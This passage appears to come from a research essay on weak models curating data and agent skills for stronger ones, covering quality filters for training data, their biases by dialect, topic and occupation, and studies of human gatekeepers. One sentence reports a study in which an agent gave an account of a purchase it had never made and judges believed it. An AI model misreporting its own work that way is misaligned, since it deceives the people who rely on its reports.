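A rule that prevents a weak model's mistake can have three effects on a stronger one. If the strong model still makes the mistake occasionally, the rule helps, as it seems to have done in SkillMentor and in the screenplay experiment. If the strong model never makes the mistake, the rule may be redundant. Qwen-3.6-27B's household skills, which included the rule about not putting objects back, left Gemini's success rate almost unchanged, at 86.8% compared with 85.9%. If the rule also forbids the strong model's better method,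 it is likely to do harm. An instruction to write only single-line commands restricts how the executor can change a spreadsheet, whereas an instruction to reopen the spreadsheet and inspect the changed cells leaves the choice of method open.

Harm is also more likely when the executor cannot ignore the guidance. Tang and colleagues put the full text of every skill into the executor's instructions, so that a failure to open the right skill would not affect their results. Gemini therefore had the small model's workarounds in its instructions throughout each task. An executor that chooses which skills to open can skip an irrelevant one, but this protects it only to a limited extent. A header about editing spreadsheets looks relevant to any spreadsheet task, and strong executors usually open the skills available to them.

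Guidance that wastes steps can make an agent fail when its step limit is tight. Sonnet took 14% more steps with its own AGENTS.md file, which only added expense. But Xiong and Tan's ALFWorld setup stops an agent after 50 actions. An agent that normally finishes in 45 would need about 51 with the same increase, so it would fail a task it could otherwise complete.

Finally, an acceptance test can mislead if it is run on the wrong executor. WikiSkill's test worked as intended, since the small model's spreadsheet skills did help the small model. But testing on a weak model favours skills that compensate for its weaknesses, including the workarounds that later lowered Gemini's score. An operator who replaces the executor keeps skills that passed their tests on the old one. Rerunning WikiSkill's 40 spreadsheet validation tasks with Gemini would probably have exposed the problem, because at the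 rates in the table it would have solved about 20 without the skills and 7 with them. Gemini's average over all five benchmarks would not have exposed it. The small model's skills raised that average from 49.5% to 52.3%, because the large gain in mathematics outweighed the loss on spreadsheets.

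## Can small models choose good training data for large ones?

For years, companies that train language models have used small models to choose training data for larger ones. A large model learns from trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages, and developers first discard most of the available pages. Having a strong model read every page would cost too much, so a small classifier usually decides which to keep. If weak selectors always discarded what stronger models need, we should see the damage in these large models. On the whole, small selectors have done well, but they are better at recognising rubbish than at picking out the best documents.

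### How a quality filter works

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues set out the usual procedure in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2026):

1. Choose a reference set, a fairly small collection of documents that people consider good.
2. Turn each document into a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers used 384 numbers per document.
3. Train a small classifier on equal numbers of reference documents and ordinary web documents, so that it learns to tell them apart.
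4. Give every web document a score between 0 and 1, which is the classifier's estimate that the document came from the reference set.
5. Keep the top-scoring share, such as 10%, and train the large model on that.

The classifier scores a page by how much more it looks like the reference set than like the rest of the web, not by whether the page is true or useful. The classifier can be very simple. Nait Saada and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted features, and many developers use fastText, a fast program that classifies text by its words.

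Filtering can leave very little of the original text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied the well-known DCLM-Baseline pipeline to a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Simple rules about language, repetition and similar features left 13% of the text. Removing duplicates and applying the classifier reduced that share to 2.1%.

The method goes back at least to GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI scored web pages with a classifier but kept them partly at random, so some low-scoring pages got through. LLaMA (2023) used Wikipedia as its reference. FineWeb-Edu (2024) had a language model grade a sample of pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades. DCLM (2024) used a Reddit forum for simple explanations and a collection of instructions with model-written answers as its reference, and chose this pair by testing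 candidate sets on benchmarks.

Small classifiers are still standard for choosing training data. Nvidia combined several to build Nemotron-CC, a dataset that researchers used widely in 2025. In *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025), He, Liu and colleagues had an OpenAI model grade documents on 11 criteria, then trained copies of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to predict scores derived from those grades. In such cases, the small model applies a stronger model's judgment with less compute.

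### Small selectors and larger learners

In *Perplexed by Perplexity* (2024), Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues tested a selector that did not rely on a stronger model. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on part of a dataset, then measured its perplexity on each remaining document. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers used these scores to select half of the documents and trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on them.

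They scored the resulting models on 33 question-answering tasks, adjusting each score for guessing:

adjusted score = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) / (1 − accuracy from guessing)

On the Pile, a collection of 22 kinds of text, the selection raised the larger model's average from 18.6 to 20.7. On Dolma, which is mostly web pages, the average rose from 19.2 to 19.8. The larger model also matched the unfiltered baseline with 1.45 times fewer training steps on the Pile and 1.14 times fewer on Dolma.

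The best selection rule for the Pile was to keep the half with the highest perplexity, while for Dolma it was to keep the middle half. Scores on symbolic problem solving fell in all four comparisons, a loss that is not visible in the averages. The sharpest fall was from 4.9 to 2.9, for the 3-billion-parameter model on the Pile. The selector had cut the Pile's shares of computer code, physics and mathematics papers, and medical articles by at least two-thirds, while the share of general web text nearly doubled. Ankner and colleagues did not test whether this caused the loss, but one would expect such a loss from a selector that judges technical material poorly.

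An earlier experiment suggests that a larger selector would have done better. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Üstün and colleagues (2023) pruned data with models of between 124 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest selector's choices led to a perplexity 2.2% better than the best result from the smallest. Ankner and colleagues used only selectors with 125 million parameters and measured answers to questions instead of perplexity, so their finding that a small selector can beat no selection is compatible with a large one doing better still.

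The method did less well in a later test. He and colleagues used perplexity selection as a baseline when training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on text from Nemotron-CC. Training on the top-ranked 100 billion tokens gave an average score of 62.7% on five benchmarks, slightly below the 63.2% from random selection. When the researchers instead drew 100 billion tokens at random from the top 700 billion, the score was 63.9%. They saw the same pattern with their own quality scores, and found that the highest-scoring documents were unusually similar to one another. Nemotron-CC had already had some cleaning, so there was less bad text for any selector to remove.

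### A small model's choices and a larger model's own

The closest parallel to a weak curator comes from instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns from examples of requests and good answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, had GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, choose examples for LLaMA2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion. They ranked each example by how little the request helped GPT-2 predict the answer:

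difficulty = perplexity of the answer given the request / perplexity of the answer alone

If GPT-2's perplexity on an answer is 20 without the request and 8 with it, the difficulty is 0.4. The researchers discarded examples with a difficulty of 1 or more and kept the most difficult of the rest. GPT-4 then compared the answers of a model trained on this selection with those of a model trained on all 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset. In the table, 1 means the two models won equally often, and higher numbers favour the model trained on the selection.

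| Selector for LLaMA2-7B | Parameters | Overlap with LLaMA2-7B's own top 5% | Score, 5% kept | Score, 10% kept | Score, 15% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | not reported | 0.936 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 28% | 1.133 | 1.101 | 1.193 |
| GPT-2-XL | 1.5 billion | 27% | 1.064 | 1.165 | 1.128 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 38% | 1.096 | 1.197 | 1.156 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 100% | 1.303 | 1.330 | 1.294 |

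LLaMA2-7B did better when trained on the 2,600 examples GPT-2 selected as best than when trained on all 52,000. Three people compared 100 pairs of answers from the two versions and preferred the selectively trained model in 50 cases and the other in 32. Using a modestly larger model to select the examples made no consistent difference.

Even so, LLaMA2-7B gained the most from examples it had chosen itself. GPT-2's selections produced between about a third and two-thirds of that gain, but took 8 minutes to make instead of 161.

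The overlap figures suggest that the loss comes from the top of the rankings, where the two models differed much more than they did overall. Across three datasets, their full rankings were similar, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.80, where 1 would mean identical order. But on Alpaca, GPT-2 did not select about 1,870 of the 2,600 examples that LLaMA2-7B ranked highest. A selector can therefore miss most of a stronger model's top choices even when their overall rankings are similar. The experiment does not show that the missed examples were the most valuable, since LLaMA2-7B's advantage may have come from a better overall mix.

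The selection method mattered more than GPT-2's size. When Li and colleagues used GPT-2 to select 5% of the data by plain perplexity, the score was 0.261, far worse than with random selection. This suggests that the criterion an operator gives a curator can matter as much as the choice of model.

### Being good at a task and being good at filtering

A model's own performance can be a poor guide to how well it selects training data. Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, studied filters that choose training data for CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The filter is itself a CLIP model, and it keeps an image and caption if they match closely enough. Across various filters, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, was uncorrelated with the performance of new models trained on the data each filter selected. One filter selected data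 as well as OpenAI's CLIP models did, although its ImageNet accuracy was 30% lower.

The filter's training examples mattered much more. Fang and colleagues started with 10 million carefully collected pairs and gradually replaced them with unfiltered ones. The filter's accuracy declined steadily, but its usefulness dropped as soon as a small portion of the examples was unfiltered, and the data it then selected were only slightly better than unselected data. Checking only the filter's accuracy would have made the problem look minor.

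The final filter was of the smallest standard size, and a much larger model trained on the data it selected reached 84.4% on ImageNet. Training the filter took less than a fiftieth of the compute used to train the models. However, the filter had been trained on 357 million images paired with captions that people had checked, and then on ImageNet's training images. Training on ImageNet presumably helped the filter choose data that would make models do well on ImageNet.

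Something similar happens with text. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ranked a sample of web documents by similarity to benchmark questions, then trained small models to predict which documents would be in the top tenth. A language model with 302 million parameters was right 82.4% of the time, and fastText 75.4%. Yet models with 7 billion parameters averaged 61.6% after training on the language model's selection and 62.2% after training on fastText's. The researchers have no explanation for this.

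The reference set had a far larger effect. The average was 56.0% with no filter, 55.9% with a filter that selected text like Wikipedia, 52.3% with one that selected text like GitHub's code, and 60.2% with one based on DCLM's reference set. A developer would gain more from choosing a better reference set than from using a larger classifier.

These results support the earlier finding that a small model can curate well without being good at the tasks. But the successful filters had clean examples or a carefully chosen measure, and their developers tested them by training new models on the data the filters selected.

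### What the filter selects

In *The Data-Quality Illusion*, which first appeared in October 2025, Nait Saada and colleagues found that quality filters often do not work by selecting web pages that resemble the reference set, contrary to what developers generally assumed. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, with several reference sets and cut-offs, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results. In most cases, stricter filtering improved the models' answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

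The more the filtered pages resemble the reference set, the better the models should be at predicting its text. As the filter became stricter, the models first improved at this and then got worse, and with two of the reference sets they ended up worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. So the training data were becoming less like the reference set while the test scores kept rising.

The reason lies in what the classifier learns. It has to separate two collections, so it looks for features that are common in one and rare in the other. For a perfect classifier, the score depends only on a ratio:

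r = frequency in the reference set / frequency on the web

score = r / (r + 1)

Suppose encyclopedia-style articles make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the web pages, while worked solutions to science problems make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web pages. The ratios are 2 for the articles and 10 for the solutions, which give scores of 0.67 and 0.91. A strict filter favours whatever is least like ordinary web text, so it will keep the worked solutions and drop the articles, even though articles are ten times as common in the reference set.

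To confirm this, the researchers scored one reference set, KnowledgePile, with its own classifier and divided it by score into ten equal parts. Stricter filtering made the models steadily better at predicting the top-scoring part and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring part, so the filter was in effect selecting within the reference set too. The top-scoring part was also closest in content to the science questions, which explains how the test scores could improve. Further training on that part alone improved a larger model's ARC-Easy score, while the same amount of training on all of KnowledgePile did not.

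The researchers also tried CRISP, which selects pages to match the reference set as closely as possible. When the reference was OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers, CRISP produced models that predicted the reference set better but did worse on the science questions. CRISP did well on the questions only when the questions themselves were the reference.

Filtered data may therefore train a better model than the reference set itself would. To test this, the researchers needed a reference set large enough to train on, so they used the top 20% of the web collection, as ranked by a filter based on OpenOrca. A model trained directly on this set scored 50.1%. They then used the set to train a second filter, and a model trained on the top 1% of pages from that filter scored 53.8%. This reference set was a fifth of a web crawl, though, so the result does not show that filtered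 web pages are better than a large collection that experts have chosen by hand.

Another experiment tested whether a higher score means better text. The researchers reasoned that a model trained on cleaner text should predict dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text itself. This was mostly true when they made text dirtier by scrambling the words in some documents, but not when they divided web pages into separate bands by filter score. Training on middling bands gave better predictions of both the bottom 30% and the top 5% than training on those bands themselves. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that the highest-scoring documents alone make poor training data.

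The filter can also learn features that have nothing to do with quality. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier based on it gave higher scores to short documents. Changing the mix of lengths in the reference set did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also gave the classifier shorter web documents for comparison. KnowledgePile did not produce the bias, so the problem depends on the reference set. The same mechanism can penalise a dialect or language that is rare in the reference set. A curator that has learned from a few example lessons could likewise prefer their length or layout.

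### How the best cut-off depends on the training budget

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) argue that how strictly to filter data should depend on how much computation training will use, which earlier methods ignored. They studied models that connect images and text. A strict filter keeps only the best data, but a long training run has to repeat them, and the model learns less with each repetition. Beyond some point, it learns more from new data of lower quality than from another pass over the good data. Goyal and colleagues therefore estimate the value of each quality band separately and choose the mixture that suits the planned training run.

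The top tenth of the text dataset Nemotron-CC contains about 630 billion tokens, while companies commonly train models on more than 15 trillion. To reach 15 trillion, a model trained only on this selection would have to read it about 24 times. In Ankner and colleagues' experiments, more than about four passes over the same text brought little further benefit.

Mizrahi and colleagues found that larger training runs favour looser filters even when nothing repeats. They measured training in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Their best option was to keep the top 3% of tokens at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 10% at around 10²² and 30% at 10²³. They summarise the trend as a formula, in which F is the percentage to keep and C is the number of FLOPs:

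F = 0.00004 × C^0.25

Ten times as much computation multiplies the share of data worth keeping by about 1.8. The formula gives 12.6% at 10²² FLOPs and reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵, although the researchers warn that the true curve may bend before then. The models behind the formula used at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so both percentages are projections. When the researchers kept a model's size fixed and trained it for longer, the best cut-off changed much more slowly.

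Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend with ordinary quality filters. The best cut-off varied with the training budget, reference set and benchmark, but they saw "no clear trend" after allowing for random variation. They suspect the results disagree because Mizrahi and colleagues relied on projections. The two groups also used different filters and data, so the exact relationship remains unsettled.

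The most extreme result supports looser filtering for large models. Mohri and colleagues took 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and trained models of various sizes on the whole sample and on five filtered versions, continuing until more training stopped helping. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the whole sample. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. The researchers then added junk text, including pages with their words in random order. This made small models worse, but the 330-million-parameter model did slightly better with most amounts of scrambled text than without it, perhaps because it could still learn which words belong together.

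Filtering still saves computation at current scales. For a full pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text only at around 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. But the experiments suggest that stronger models can learn from some of the rejected text that is useless to weak ones.

A similar problem arises in a repository when the operator upgrades the executor. Material that was too messy for the old model may be useful to the new one, and agents in SkillEvolBench learned more from condensed records than from polished skills. But the comparison with training is limited, because a large model can tolerate bad training text by learning from good and bad text separately, while an executor has to work from what it can read during one task. A longer list of skills can make it miss the right one.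 A stronger executor is therefore a better reason to keep more of the original trajectories than to add more skills to the repository.

### From web pages to written lessons

The main difference between a web corpus and a repository is redundancy. Suppose a filter discards 90% of all pages, and 50 pages explain the same useful idea. If the filter's decisions about those pages were independent, the chance of losing every explanation would be:

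0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

That is about 0.5%. If only one trajectory contains a lesson and the curator discards 90% of such lessons, the chance of losing it is 90%. Different treatments of the same idea, such as a textbook chapter, a forum answer and a lecture transcript, protect it because at least one is likely to pass the filter. Exact copies of a page would not help much, because they would all get the same score.

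Mizrahi and colleagues found evidence that the web has many such substitutes. They compared DCLM's filter with a version of their own that looked for text resembling 39 varied benchmarks. The two filters' top tenths shared only 32% of their documents, yet models trained on the two selections performed almost equally well on those 39 benchmarks and ten others. An operator could not count on the same result from two curators that agreed on only a third of their lessons, because an executor that needs the rule about requesting a second page of invoices gains nothing from a well-written skill about currencies.

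Some agent experience is redundant too. Every accounts agent that uses the billing tool will eventually encounter a customer with more than 50 invoices. If ten trajectories contain the same lesson and the curator has an independent 10% chance of recognising it in each, it has a 65% chance of recognising it at least once. The encouraging results from training data probably apply to such ordinary lessons. They apply least to a method that the executor found only once, or one that the curator rejects every time for the same reason.

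Redundancy also protects a model against false statements. Mohri and colleagues had GPT-5 mini check web documents that shared keywords with exam questions. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it, so a model that learned from all of them would mostly learn the truth. The researchers expect that a model would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough documents said so. A repository may have no other entry to contradict a wrong one, such as the invented rule about Mondays.

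Developers of filters can also recover from mistakes. Common Crawl still holds the pages that earlier filters rejected, so anyone can apply a new filter to the same archive and train another model to see whether it helps. Mizrahi and colleagues trained more than 500 models to compare selection methods. An operator can compare curators this way only if the discarded trajectories still exist.

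## What do quality filters systematically leave out?

When many web pages explain the same idea, a quality filter is likely to keep at least one. But it may reject them all if they share a trait that lowers their scores, such as the slang of one forum. Researchers have looked for such traits by comparing what filters reject with what they keep. Rejection rates differ a good deal between topics, occupations, dialects and writing styles, often for reasons that seem to have little to do with accuracy.

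### High school newspapers

In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from US high school newspapers. Students all over the country write for these newspapers, so the researchers could compare places within one kind of writing. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban ZIP codes.

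*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) reused the rebuilt filter and describes it as a logistic regression that separates ordinary web pages from a reference set of Wikipedia articles, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. The procedure does not refer to schools or income. Articles from wealthier areas were presumably closer to the reference set in vocabulary and style.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with other measures of quality, and the scores did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim. So higher scores for articles from wealthier schools may not mean that those articles are better, even if the schools have more help with editing.

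### Whose websites survive

Lucy and colleagues extended the question to 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They used that page to identify the site's topic and location, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, and, for people, their occupations. They then ran ten filters on another page from the same site. Four were classifiers of the same design, each trained to distinguish a different reference set from the same ordinary web pages. The others were a perplexity filter, a set of hand-written rules and four programs that check whether a page is in English.

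The researchers compared the classifiers in two separate tests, one keeping only the highest-scoring 10% of pages and the other removing the lowest-scoring 10%. A filter that favored no group would keep about 10% of every group in the first test and remove about 10% in the second. The table lists the groups with the highest rates.

| Reference set | Topic kept most often | Occupation kept most often | Occupation removed most often |
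|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | news and media (27%) | correspondent (38%) | home inspector (33%) |
| Reddit-linked pages | news and media (32%) | game developer (43%) | home inspector (31%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | news and media (28%) | correspondent (32%) | quilter (25%) |
| Wikipedia | research and universities (26%) | laureate (35%) | wedding planner (21%) |

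Only the reference set changed from row to row, so that must be why a game developer did best with one classifier and a laureate with another. Home inspectors' pages may contain more advertising than journalists' pages, which would justify some of the low scores.

In occupations that a classifier already scored highly, pages with more of the occupation's own vocabulary scored higher, but in the lowest-scoring occupations such pages gained nothing or scored lower. With some reference sets, a quilter's detailed page about quilting would score no higher than one written in general terms.

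The filtering method also matters. A classifier and a perplexity filter were both based on Wikipedia alone, but the correlation between their topic rankings was only 0.38.

Lucy and colleagues expected organisations to do better than individuals because they can afford professional editing, but the filters generally kept individuals' pages more often. Scores had no significant link with a country's GDP and only a small one with an occupation's prestige, so the filters do not simply favour money or status. The English-checking programs showed a clearer geographical pattern. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe, partly because of unfamiliar names and pages in two languages.

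### Word lists and dialect

Some developers also use a blocklist, which excludes any page that contains even one forbidden word. Unlike a classifier, a blocklist has no reference set and learns nothing, so its mistakes are weaker evidence about curators, but they are easier to trace.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the blocklist used to filter C4, a dataset made from Common Crawl pages of April 2019. The list, originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity.

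The researchers also used a program that estimates a page's dialect from its wording. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages that the program classed as African American English, a variety with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. It removed 32% of the pages classed as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested in *Data Caricatures* whether newer filters have the same effect. They ran 16 model-based filters on web pages that the same program had sorted by dialect, and 13 of them were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference set, so a formal reference set does not always produce this bias. They also found that pages classed as African American English made up about 0.03% of the FineWeb dataset but only 0.0009%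 of FineWeb-Edu, the part that an educational filter keeps.

These figures are less reliable than they look. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers check C4 pages that the program labelled as African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages where the program was least confident, but in only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and musicians' names. A quality filter should remove such lists, so part of the gap between dialects may not be bias. The same doubt applies to the 42% that Dodge and colleagues reported.

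Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested C4's word list and filters built like GPT-3's on web pages from August 2024. They counted mentions of real people whose gender and origin they could look up. The word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A filter that used Reddit-linked pages as its reference removed a larger share of the mentions of Western men (44.6%) than of Western women (33.1%). This filter discarded 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. A developer who replaces one filter with another therefore changes which people are left out, and may let through text that the old filter was meant to remove.

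Stranisci and Hardmeier also reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers have become less open about their filters. Outsiders can retest only the filters they can obtain or rebuild.

### Filters that imitate a language model's grades

FineWeb-Edu's filter imitates grades from a language model, Llama-3-70B, so the grading instructions, rather than a reference set, define quality. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reproduces most of these instructions. A page can earn up to five points, and it may get the second even if it presents information in "a disorganized manner and incoherent writing style". The third point is for text that introduces key concepts from school curricula, and the fifth is for text perfectly suited to teaching at primary or grade school.

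FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). A cut-off of 2 points keeps 5.4 trillion of them, and the stricter cut-off of 3, which FineWeb-Edu uses, keeps 1.3 trillion. The 4.1 trillion tokens in between come from pages that have some educational value but don't earn the third point. Under the scoring instructions, disorganised writing is one reason to withhold that point, so an engineer's rough notes on a problem that no school teaches could be correct and original and still end up in that band.

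In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz measured how much presentation affects a page's quality score. They told a 72-billion-parameter model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's filter and two similar ones from Nvidia. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's filter and by about 0.4 with each of Nvidia's. At a cut-off of 3, the filters accepted roughly 5% to 7% of the pages only after the rewrite. FineWeb-Edu's scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

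Some of this increase may be justified, since a clear rewrite can be better training text than a muddled original. The rewriting model may also have changed the content in places. But the researchers set out to change the presentation, and that was enough to reverse thousands of decisions.

The grades used to train the filters may be part of the problem. Human graders who followed the same instructions scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B did. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most with the rewrite, so the difference may be smaller on ordinary pages. Other language models can also be unreliable graders. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini sometimes labelled mild phrases such as "shut up" as toxic, and that its researchers corrected some of the labels by hand.

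Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also found large differences between subject areas, with science among the highest-scoring. This supports Lucy and colleagues' earlier finding that quality filters select by topic. Retests on newer filters have broadly reproduced the findings about topic and dialect. None of these retests covered the wealth or location of a writer's school, so they do not show whether the newspaper result holds for newer filters.

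### One standard for many languages

Developers have reused FineWeb-Edu's grading instructions for other languages with few changes. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* adds only information about the language. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) and *Fanar* (2025), which describe the development of Arabic models, report grading Arabic pages with the same instructions, so those pages have to meet a standard written for English.

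That standard can still be useful. In the Tahakom project, the educational filter kept 136.9 billion words and a fastText filter kept 170.6 billion, yet the smaller selection produced the more accurate model. The educational filter matched the language model's grades only roughly. Its macro F1 score, which gives every grade equal weight and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.48, close to the 0.50 reported for FineWeb-Edu's filter. Higher average accuracy can also hide the loss of a particular kind of text. Ankner and colleagues' filter, for example, raised the average but lowered scores on symbolic problems.

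In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained filters on many languages at once. They contrasted a reference set that includes exam questions, chatbot conversations and Wikipedia text with random web pages, which they assume to be mostly boilerplate, informal prose or noise. Models trained on text chosen by the multilingual filter had slightly higher average accuracy than models trained on text chosen by a single-language filter (42.4% versus 41.9% in Chinese, and 38.6% versus 37.5% in Spanish).

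A filter trained only on Nordic languages could not have relied on French vocabulary, yet it selected better French training data, by average accuracy, than a filter trained on French. Turki and colleagues could not determine whether such filters detect something about meaning or only formatting that the reference texts share across languages, such as Wikipedia's markup. If they detect formatting, a good page without it will get a low score in every language.

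The researchers also tried replacing the random pages used for contrast with more demanding ones, which an earlier classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Such pages tend to be fluent but not very useful. The change improved the results for French and Spanish, presumably because the new classifier could no longer succeed just by recognising fluent writing.

### What a single score loses

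A filter that gives each page one score has to trade different kinds of quality against each other. Suppose one page gets 4 out of 5 for both neatness and depth, while another gets 1 for neatness and 5 for depth. The first averages 4 and the second averages 3, so a strict filter will keep pages like the first and may discard the deepest material in the collection.

In a study by He and colleagues, a language model gave each document 11 grades, for qualities such as correct language, depth, reasoning and difficulty. The grades were strongly correlated, so averaging them counts what they have in common several times. The researchers used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to convert the grades into four uncorrelated scores. They then took the best documents on each score and combined the selections, which overlapped by less than 2%.

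A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the combined selection averaged about 66% on five benchmarks, compared with 63% for random selection and less than 60% for the documents with the highest average across the same four scores. The new scores mix the original criteria and have no simple meaning, so it is hard to say what kind of document the average excluded. But the combined selection used the same four scores, which suggests that the loss came from averaging them.

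### How a reference set creates a blind spot

No reference set can cover every kind of good text. The random web pages used for contrast will include some of the good text it misses, and the classifier treats all these pages as examples of what to reject. If the reference set contains no repair advice from forums, for example, any such advice in the training data will be among the examples to reject.

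In a logistic regression, each feature that helps to separate the two collections, such as vocabulary, layout or sentence structure, has a weight. The weights of the features in a page add up to a total, z, which determines the score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose formal sentences add 2 to z and headings add 1, while slang subtracts 2 and unfinished lines subtract 1. A formal page with headings and a serious factual error has a z of 3 and a score of 0.95. A forum post that correctly explains how to repair a boiler, but in slang and unfinished lines, has a z of −3 and a score of 0.05. Rewriting the post in formal sentences with headings would raise its score to 0.95 without changing the advice.

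Such a filter can improve the training data, because formal writing and useful content often occur together, but it misses useful pages that lack the usual features. Nait Saada and colleagues likewise conclude that the quality these classifiers measure is closely related to similarity in style or subject. When they used mathematical web pages as the reference set, the strictest filter made models worse at science questions, probably because the pages it selected were too specialised.

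To find a filter's blind spots, a developer has to run it and examine what it rejects, because they can't be predicted from the reference set alone. Two filters based on Wikipedia ranked topics quite differently, and some Wikipedia-based filters did not penalise African American English.

### A tidy trajectory and a messy one

An agent's curator may have something like a reference set too. It could consist of the sample skills in the curator's instructions, the skills already in the repository, and the examples of good work in the curator's own training data. Suppose the accounts agent has twice been asked to total the open invoices of a customer who has 1,320 of them. These are invented records of the two attempts:

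| | Tidy trajectory | Messy trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | a numbered plan | a mistyped command |
| Failed commands | none | five |
| Method | requests 27 pages of invoices and adds up the amounts | finds that the customer's monthly statement already gives the open balance |
| Check | confirms that the last page has fewer than 50 invoices | compares the statement with a hand count for a customer who has 12 invoices |
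| Final report | a clear summary | a single number |
| Result | correct | correct |

The messy trajectory contains the better method, which needs one request instead of 27 and cannot miss a page. The tidy trajectory only repeats what the repository's skill about pages already covers. But a curator that judges by resemblance to that skill would keep the tidy trajectory and discard the messy one. This would happen even if the curator could judge success perfectly, because both answers are correct. If executors usually discover new methods by trial and error, the curator would make this mistake repeatedly.

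The filter studies did not test curators of agents' work, so applying their results to trajectories is an inference. Two experiments with agents partly support it. Lù and colleagues found that judges sometimes believed an agent's account of a purchase it had not made, so a good presentation can mislead a model that reads trajectories. Lei and colleagues found that condensed records of past attempts helped agents more on new tasks than finished skills did, which suggests that tidying can remove useful details. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz compared tidy and messy versions of the same web pages, but neither agent experiment did this with trajectories. The example here also rests on two assumptions, that a curator would choose the tidy trajectory and that better methods tend to come from messier attempts.

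A curator might also do better than a web filter. The filters that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested use a 110-million-parameter model that can read only 512 tokens at a time. A language-model curator can read far more of a trajectory, and the operator can tell it to compare methods and ignore presentation. But a curator given Anthropic's sample instruction to ignore one-off debugging notes could reasonably treat the messy trajectory as one and leave out the monthly statement.

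## What does research on human gatekeepers show about missed work?

If a curator discards a messy trajectory, nobody learns how useful it would have been. Similarly, studies of web filters can describe the rejected pages but seldom show what a model would have gained from them. Research on human gatekeepers can follow what happens to work after it is rejected. When a journal turns down a paper, the authors usually publish it elsewhere, and anyone can then count its citations. Similar studies cover grant committees and managers who choose among their colleagues' ideas.

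The research is mixed on whether experts reject brilliant work. Gatekeepers predict average quality fairly well, but they are less reliable with outstanding or unusual work. Expertise improves their judgement and also makes them harsher.

### Average quality

In a study published online in December 2014, Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. They compared what later happened to the accepted and rejected manuscripts, as Bloom explains for *The BMJ* in *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014). The three journals accepted 62 manuscripts and rejected 946, of which 757 later appeared elsewhere, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014). On average, the accepted papers were cited more than those 757. Among the rejected papers, those sent to outside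 reviewers did better than those an editor had rejected without review (desk rejection).

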